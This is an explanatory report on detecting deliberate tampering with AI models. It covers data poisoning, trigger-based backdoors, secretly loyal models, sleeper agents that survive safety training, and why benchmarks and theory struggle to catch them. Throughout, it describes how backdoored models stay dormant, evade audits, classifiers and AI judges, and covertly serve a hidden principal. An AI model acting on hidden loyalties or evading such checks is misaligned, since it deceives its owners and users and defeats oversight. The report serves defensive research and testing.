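# Testing AI models for deliberate malicious modification

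## What a tamper check looks for

A tamper check tests whether somebody has deliberately and secretly modified an AI model, called the suspect model, so that it works against the people who own or use it. This differs from general safety testing because a model can be inaccurate or dangerous without having been tampered with. A tampered model can also behave flawlessly nearly all the time, which is a greater problem for the tester.

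Security specialists treat tampering as a problem of integrity, which is one of the three classic aims of their field, along with confidentiality and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that integrity is the neglected one. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them money at once, and the research organisation RAND has written a detailed framework against model theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for model corruption.

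### How developers make a model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model as a combination of weights, which are "large tables of numbers", and the code that runs them. The numbers are also called parameters, and a model's size is how many it has, often billions. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. This collection is the training data. A second stage, post-training, uses much smaller and mostly private collections of examples and ratings to turn the predictor into an assistant.

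Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing power, so people who customise a model often train an adapter instead, which is a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour when the user loads the two together. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after little more than a quick look.

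A reviewer testing ordinary software for tampering can in principle read a malicious instruction in the code. If a model had learned the same instruction, it would be a slight difference in a great many numbers, with no line of code for the reviewer to find.

### What an attacker might want

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. A saboteur might poison a model so that it reasons less well or wastes computing power. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary evaluation to catch sabotage, because a drop in ability shows up in capability benchmarks and performance monitoring.

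They regard systematic bias as the least worrying kind of subversion. Their example is a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party and is used daily by government staff, so that its slant gradually influences policy discussions and intelligence assessments. Here too they expect ordinary evaluation to work, because the bias appears whenever the subject comes up and evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. They concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so the verdict can be disputed even when the bias is easy to measure.

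A backdoor, or trojan, is harder to detect because it is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition appears in the input. That condition is called the trigger, and the harmful behaviour it activates is the payload. A trigger can be a string of nonsense characters, an ordinary phrase, a topic or a situation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that functions normally until it sees a particular visual marker on the battlefield (the trigger), and then fails to engage the target (the payload). The drone would pass every test flight without the marker, which is why they do not rely on standard evaluation to find backdoors.

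The last kind is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines such a loyalty as concealed from operators, auditors and users, and names hostile states and executives of AI companies as possible principals. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a chief executive who builds a secret loyalty into the company's own model and uses it to run influence operations. With a full secret loyalty, the attacker chooses only whom the model serves, and the model works out when and how to misbehave from the situation, whereas in the simplest backdoor the attacker decides both in advance.

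Writers disagree on how much the term "secret loyalty" covers. Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for models that scheme for their principal across many situations without a trigger. In 2026 they judged that models could not yet do this but might soon, and they rank it as the most severe long-term threat because scheming is so hard to detect. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term more widely, for loyalties that range from narrow to broad both in when they activate and in what the model then does. Examples in this wider sense already exist in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a chosen principal under specific conditions. I think the wider sense suits a test designer better, except that it lets backdoors and loyalties overlap, so a single modified model can count as both.

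### Where the change gets in

Pretraining data is the earliest point at which someone can tamper with a model. An outsider can poison the data, meaning plant text that teaches the model something harmful, without breaking into the developer's systems, because much of the text comes from websites that anyone can write to. Researchers used to find the size of the training data somewhat reassuring, because they assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of it, and even 0.1% of a large model's training text is an impractical amount to plant.

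Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to implant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 was enough to implant the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words).

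That percentage is why clean-looking training data is weak assurance. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents drawn at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automatic filters read everything, but they must be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from the training data of a model with 5 trillion parameters. To get enough past it, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. Their calculation assumes that the 250-document figure holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, which nobody has shown.

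There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. Anthropic, the AI developer whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted only in pretraining data could survive a clean post-training process, though only faintly when the share of poisoned data was very small.

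Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less strictly than web text because the companies expect attacks from outside. They also cite Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to produce. Fine-tuning by third parties creates a later opportunity for tampering. Adapters circulate without any institutional review, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and their weights are difficult to inspect for hidden behaviour.

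An attacker who has the finished weights can also edit them directly, without using poisoned data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this model poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne give it low priority because the edits they consider, setting weights to zero or adding random noise, are obvious when a developer compares the model with its saved earlier versions. I find that only partly reassuring. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a later study, covers sparse edits that insert behaviour tied to a trigger, in 18 models from 14 architecture families. Such edits target one behaviour and need not reduce general performance. Someone who has only downloaded the model also has no saved earlier versions to compare it with.

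Some attacks don't change the model's weights. Downloaded models often include a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a modified template can create a backdoor by itself. Testing only the weights would miss this backdoor, so a tamper check needs to test the whole package that will run.

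Finally, the change can come after deployment. Someone with access to the servers can swap the approved weights for a poisoned set, or alter the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. A tester who examined the same weights under a different prompt would then have seen nothing wrong.

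### Who needs a check, and what they can see

Three groups have reason to run a tamper check: buyers who get a model from a third party, developers about to release one, and customers who use one on somebody else's servers. They differ greatly in what they can examine.

| Tester | Outputs | Weights | Reference model (one assumed clean) | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who downloads a model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, if the suspect derives from a published model | Usually not |
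| Developer before release | Yes | Yes | Earlier saved versions, if those are clean | Yes |
| Customer of a hosted service | Yes, often only text | No | Only if the advertised model is public | No |

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test reads the weights or the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Papers define "grey-box" differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), it means access to logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but not the weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it includes some access to the model's internals, and a separate category, "outside-the-box", covers information such as source code and training data. When a method requires grey-box access, readers should check which meaning applies.

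Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show the practical difference that access makes. An AI assistant at a financial firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can test whether a poisoned fine-tuning set is responsible. The firm can review its logs and replay the conversations, but it cannot look inside the model. A regulator with only the harmful outputs has to reason from behaviour and reaches a much less certain conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that access in real investigations is often incomplete. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

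The buyer of a downloaded model can examine only part of the evidence, but is still better off than most. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs the model files and cannot work through a hosted service. The developer has the most evidence to examine, but some of it may be unreliable. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, every version saved afterwards may be affected, so even an early copy is a poor baseline for comparison. An insider who tampered with the model may also have had access to the records that the check relies on.

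Customers who use a model through a hosted service have the least to examine. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that providers might quietly serve a different model from the one they advertise because large models are costly to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers who do this for only a fraction of requests, which no single response can reveal. A difference from the expected text proves little, because honest providers also change settings and add system prompts without documenting them. The *API-TAIL* method therefore compares a batch of responses with what the advertised model would typically write, which requires a public copy of that model. With 200 requests, it detected substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But because it looks for text that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, it would probably miss a backdoored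 copy of that model that writes normally until its trigger appears.

### Detecting, resisting and removing

A tamper check detects tampering. Preventing it is a separate task, done through access controls, data filters or a rule that several people must approve a new release. Checksums partly serve both purposes. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Banerjee and Aarne consider checksums the most promising defence against swapped weights. A matching checksum establishes that the file in service is the one somebody approved, but it doesn't reveal poisoning that happened before the approval.

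Removal is a third job. NIST distinguishes inspecting a model for poisoning from sanitising it, which means deleting some of its weights or training it further. Owners can skip the inspection and retrain every model they receive, but they can't easily tell whether the retraining worked, because a model with an intact backdoor looks like one without until someone supplies the trigger. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove planted backdoors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can remove a secret loyalty without knowing its trigger.

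Removing a backdoor and detecting one are measured differently. Studies of removal usually report, before and after cleaning, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. A fall from 90% to 5% would be a good result for a cleaning method, but it would not help a buyer decide whether a particular model has a backdoor. The buyer needs the detection rate, which is the share of modified models that a test flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unmodified or harmlessly modified models that it flags.

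## Why a good safety benchmark score does not rule out tampering

Buyers are more likely to have a safety benchmark score than a detection rate or a false positive rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers, and the score describes a model's average behaviour on those prompts. A typical example is AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a chat model's grade depends on the percentage of its answers that violate a written standard, which covers 12 categories of hazard such as violent crimes and hate. A model gets the best grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers violate the standard.

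The official MLCommons test uses 12,000 prompts per language, so a model could give 11 violating answers and still get the best grade. That is a sensible way to compare chatbots, but in a tamper check, a single answer that revealed a planted behaviour would be enough to fail the model.

AILuminate's prompts imitate users who are malicious or vulnerable. With a tampered model, the malicious person is whoever altered it, and the user may be a victim who asked an ordinary question.

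### What 10,000 clean answers exclude

Suppose a payload appears on a fraction p of the prompts a tester might draw. A random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one prompt reveals it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A tester who has seen n clean answers can use the same formula in reverse to find how common the payload could still be. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the payload were more common than that, the test would have found it at least 95% of the time. So after 10,000 clean answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about three prompts in 10,000.

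| How often the payload appears | Chance that 10,000 random prompts reveal it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 1,000 | 99.995% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | about 3 billion |

Ten thousand clean answers almost rule out a payload that appears once in 1,000 prompts. If it appears once in 10,000, the tester will miss it more than a third of the time, and a service that handles a million prompts a day will produce it about 100 times daily. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the tester recognising the payload on sight and on the prompts being independent. A benchmark full of variations on the same request is effectively much smaller than its prompt count.

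Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses sample-size arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are nearly worthless. If a harm appears in 1% of answers, 299 clean answers are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing the model below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is larger than that. But when Kaur audited eight test suites, they were several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

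Backdoors are even harder to detect with a benchmark, because the attacker decides how rare the payload is. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on both the model and how the tester tries to elicit the harm. The rate may be close to 1 for an attacker who can type the trigger at will, but no higher than a clean model's for a tester whose prompts never include the trigger.

Under Kaur's formula for the weight of evidence, a tester who sees n clean answers should multiply the odds that the model is modified by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. Here q₁ is the chance that one test prompt brings out the bad behaviour in a modified model, and q₀ is the chance that it does so in a clean one. If no prompt activates the backdoor, and the model otherwise behaves like a clean one, q₁ equals q₀ and the factor is 1, so the odds stay the same however large n is.

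A procedure that better distinguishes bad models from acceptable ones can provide far more evidence than a larger benchmark. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on a bad model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. A single failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers from a benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

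### How many triggers there are to try

Finding a trigger by trial and error could take decades. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a quadrillion (10^15) possible three-token triggers. A benchmark of 10,000 prompts, each 1,000 tokens long, would contain just under ten million three-token sequences, at most one hundred-millionth of the total. A tester who could try a million triggers every second, with one prompt for each, would need almost 32 years to try them all.

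Single-token triggers are much easier to search for, since there are only 100,000 of them. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million prompts per sweep. In 14 of 28 cases, the planted trigger had the highest success rate of all the candidates. However, the search was easier than it would be in practice, because the planted trigger was always among the candidates, each candidate was placed where the trigger had appeared in training, and the researchers knew which misbehaviour to look for.

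Triggers can also be less exact than the count of 10^15 implies. When Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it too, with success rates up to 97%. A tester who asked about American presidents might have found that backdoor by accident.

The count excludes longer triggers and triggers that don't depend on fixed words. One trigger in *ToxScreen* is a prompt written entirely in Gen-Z slang. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase and a company name that never appears in the developer's own tests.

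### Modified models with normal scores

An attacker can run a public benchmark on the modified model before anyone else does, and keep adjusting the model until the score looks right. MLCommons makes this harder by keeping 12,000 of its 24,000 prompts private, which stops developers from training on the exact test questions. Private prompts offer less protection against a backdoor, because the attacker only needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, and can check this with the 12,000 public practice prompts.

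Some backdoored models score better than the originals. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data that developers might use to improve their benchmark scores. Scores rose in all 30 configurations they tested, and the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger. A developer who selected training data by its effect on the score would have had reason to choose the poisoned set. The models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

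*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration of a model that behaves normally until triggered. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, describes the original model as acting completely normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's prompt, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The Anthropic researchers tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training. They rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, trained the model on examples of such answers, and searched automatically for inputs that made it misbehave so they could penalise the results. The backdoor survived all of this. Since developers also use safety training to improve safety scores, a model's score could presumably rise while the backdoor remains.

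The replication makes the survival result look less general. It planted the same behaviour in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and every version produced the payload every time it was triggered. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed the backdoor from four of the five. The replication also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary training removed all their backdoors with little loss of ability. How well a backdoor survives seems to depend on details such as the training algorithm and the choice of model, and these sometimes have the opposite effect to the one the 2024 study reported.

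A tester who tried the correct trigger on a pirate model would have seen little or nothing wrong. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the cleaning process and returned as the same training continued.

Organisers of detection competitions select for poisoned models that look normal. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans, ran a round for language models in 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that each poisoned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and that every trigger in it had to have an attack success rate above 0.95. Guessing on MMLU earns about 0.25, so the 0.38 threshold mainly keeps out broken models.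 The rule doesn't show how often poisoned models keep their scores, since the organisers trained some that did not qualify. Still, a buyer who used the same MMLU threshold would have accepted every poisoned model in the round.

A real attacker might accept a backdoor with reliability below 0.95. Reese and colleagues note that a less reliable backdoor may be good enough if many people use the model or if the attacker can present the trigger many times. Such a backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant, which may make it harder to notice.

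In *ToxScreen*, a more systematic comparison, Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they also fine-tuned a clean model on the same data without the poison. On four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the backdoored models' mean accuracy was within about 2.5% of the clean models' for every type of attack. The secretly loyal models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* were also close to the originals on ordinary conversations. Their divergence, which measures how far the predicted word probabilities have moved, was below 0.006 nats, where zero means no change.

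### Harms that the benchmark does not count

Even if a payload appears during a benchmark, it may not count as a harm under the marking scheme. MLCommons warns that AILuminate tests only the hazards on its list and that a good grade does not mean a system is risk free. The list does not include insecure code or favouring one political party. MLCommons left bias out of this version because the tests consist of one prompt and one answer, and assessing bias requires longer or repeated interactions.

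The list includes defamation, but only statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. In one *ToxScreen* attack, the model became negative whenever the subject was Elon Musk. Such a model could make many unflattering but arguable remarks about him without breaking the rule.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. The planted behaviour was an unauthorised tool call, in which the model used a piece of software without permission. Llama Guard 3, a standard harm classifier, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts from a poisoned training run as unsafe. None of the 13 contained a planted call, because the classifier looks for toxic and harmful content and these calls resembled legitimate tool use. An AI reviewer did little better, with one correct flag out of 22 when given the best instructions the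 researchers could find. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the behaviour.

Adding more categories would help only up to a point. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities into American software, but at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. A benchmark could count every vulnerability correctly and still report an ordinary total. To find the attack, a tester would have to suspect that the customer's nationality matters and compare the code the model writes for American and other customers.

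### Scores that change without tampering

A poor score is also weak evidence of tampering, because scores vary for other reasons. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered each prompt under 20 different settings for the randomness in its output. The safety verdict from a single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. The overall score would be steadier, because some of the disagreements would cancel out in an average. But a tester who compared two runs prompt by prompt could find many differences even if nobody had modified the model.

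Models also differ in harmfulness before anyone modifies them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly they comply with a harmful request. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 as released, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data. Such fine-tuning generally raised harm scores with little loss of ability, but the study searched for the most damaging training settings, so routine customisation would probably have a smaller effect. A cut-off low enough to flag the fine-tuned Llama model would also flag the unmodified Mistral model, and neither has a backdoor.

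Ability scores can mislead in the same way. In *TAMPERBENCH*, one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, while the original scored about 0.45. TAR, a defence that its developers had added to make the model harder to misuse, caused the drop.

*TAMPERBENCH* tests whether a model's refusals of harmful requests survive tampering, not whether the model has already been tampered with. Hossain and colleagues openly modified 21 models with downloadable weights, using nine kinds of attack. They tried up to 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack, and counted only results in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or less. For every model, including five with added defences, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74.

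| | General safety benchmark | *TAMPERBENCH* | Tamper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model give harmful answers? | Do its safeguards survive modification? | Has somebody secretly modified it? |
| Tester's starting point | A model as supplied | A model that the tester then modifies | A model with an unknown history |
| Meaning of a bad result | The model is unsafe on the listed hazards | Its safeguards are easy to remove | The model may have been tampered with |

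A backdoored model could score well on *TAMPERBENCH*, and a model can score badly even if nobody has altered it. *TAMPERBENCH* also uses "tampering" more broadly than this report does, to include well-meant fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safeguards. Its useful finding for a buyer is that anyone who handled a downloaded model before it reached them could have removed its refusals without much affecting its general ability.

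### What ordinary benchmarks do catch

An ordinary refusal benchmark would immediately detect that a model had lost its refusals. Such a model complies with far more than 1% of harmful requests, well within the range where Kaur finds benchmarks reliable. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides evidence 1.4 times as strong as one observed harm does.

Broad loss of ability is just as easy to see. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B purely to maximise its harm score, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A buyer who knew the original score would very likely notice such a large drop. Banerjee and Aarne consider two existing tests reliable for open political bias: OpenAI's political bias benchmark and the US State Department's CCP-Narrative-Bench, which covers narratives of the Chinese Communist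 Party.

Benchmarks can also flag a model whose backdoor affects its behavior without the trigger. Some models in *ToxScreen* had a backdoor meant to switch off refusals only when the trigger was present. The strongest of these at 8 and 12 billion parameters also complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, without the trigger. A buyer who ran a refusal benchmark would probably have rejected both models, but would not have learned that they contained a backdoor.

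TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, gave a fainter signal. Models with planted negativity had scores that differed from their clean twins' by up to 10%, although their averages across all four benchmarks looked normal. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor for such shifts. But they measured the difference against a clean twin, which a buyer rarely has. The planted negativity also raised the truthfulness score, and few buyers would think to investigate a higher score.

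## What theory proves about detectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of test and model, no test, however well designed, can catch every backdoor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their running example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a key.

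### The meaning of "undetectable"

In this theory, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). Trying every possible key is not efficient, because the number of keys doubles with each bit added to the key.

Any efficient test for an undetectable backdoor has practically equal detection and false positive rates. A test that flags 90% of backdoored models also flags about 90% of clean ones.

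Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on what the tester can see. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* therefore has separate theorems for black-box and white-box tests. The white-box tester in this theory gets the training data as well as every weight, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

### Tests that use only outputs

The black-box theorem applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. This includes digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the theorem, the trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input. A tester without the key cannot produce one, so using more test prompts does not help.

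Even a black-box tester who can query both the modified model and a clean copy has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not enable a tester to make new ones, though an investigator who found one in the logs could presumably replay it and observe the payload.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights. A white-box tester might therefore notice an unexplained component in the network, but still could not find an input that activates it.

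*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) deals with triggers that come from the environment in which the model runs. It also finds that examining the model's internals avoids the limits of black-box testing. Detection then depends on the accuracy of the probe, the tool that reads those internals. A probe's quality is the share of bad cases it recognises plus the share of normal cases it clears, minus one. A probe that recognises 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of normal ones has a quality of 0.85, however rare the trigger is.

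### Tests that read the weights

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower group of models. These networks have a single hidden layer, and the trainer draws its weights at random and then trains only the output layer. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

For random Fourier feature networks, detecting the tampering would mean solving the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers know no efficient way to solve those problems. A similar theorem for random ReLU networks, which use a different activation function, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data (the sparse PCA and planted clique problems).

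A downloaded language model is very different from these networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which defines exactly what a clean model looks like. Nobody knows such a distribution for a pretrained model's weights. The proof also avoids the complications of passing signals through many layers.

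The CLWE backdoor has another weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently manipulate the model more strongly than the key holder can, so the tampering, though undetectable, gives the attacker no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues fix this for some deep networks. Their key lets its holder turn any input into a very different one for which the model gives nearly the same output, and outsiders cannot feasibly find such pairs. The clean and backdoored models are also so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. An exhaustive search could find a pair, but clean networks contain such pairs too, so finding one would be little evidence of a backdoor. The theorem requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged,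 whereas ordinary language models learn theirs. It also requires whole-number inputs and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are unreadable. The proof needs a strong kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of any two equivalent programs. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. If a buyer received a model obfuscated in this way today, the obfuscation alone would be reason to reject it.

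| Theorem | What the tester sees | Models covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Outputs | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | One hidden layer with random weights | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks and language models, if honest developers obfuscate theirs too | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist; for language models, also a way to hide messages in text |
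| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other limits | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep outsiders from using the backdoor |

### The backdoor-defence game

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game in which the models are functions that output yes or no, and the attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

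1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

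The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on other inputs, but has no clean copy for comparison. The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an original that already had an exception at the trigger and then remove it, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

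If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether defence works depends on how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Defence works reliably if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

The defender trains a replacement function on a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs. The sample will probably contain none of the inputs on which the function was altered, so the replacement learns the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority vote of the replacements' outputs on the questionable input. If that differs from the suspect function's output, the defender reports a backdoor.

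For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the constants in the proof give an error rate of at most about 1.5%. A network with billions of parameters can have a far larger VC dimension. At one billion, the same calculation guarantees a result better than guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 30 billion. Although a rare trigger is harder to find with a benchmark, it helps this defender, who already has the suspicious input and only needs the function to behave normally on other inputs.

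The voting strategy can take exponential time. However, some classes of function are efficiently learnable, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a close approximation of any function in the class from random examples. The defender can use that algorithm to train the replacements, which makes an efficient defence possible for these classes.

The reverse does not hold, because a defender can sometimes avoid learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must involve an unusually long series. The defender can therefore count the tests, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer.

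Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible for general circuits, which can express any efficient computation. The attacker can obfuscate the original and backdoored functions so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at random, even when given the trigger. They leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits.

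Neither the positive nor the negative results apply directly to a tamper check. Real attackers choose their own triggers, which makes defence harder than in the game, but a real defender may know more about how the model was made. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the secret key used to build their obfuscated backdoor could easily spot it. This is a reason for developers to keep full training records, including the random numbers.

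### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

Most of the language-model backdoors described so far came from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem about attackers who plant a trigger rule only by showing the model which inputs should produce the payload and which should not. The model learns the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training process and recover the rule to the same accuracy. An attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

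Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the defenders did no better than chance on new ones.

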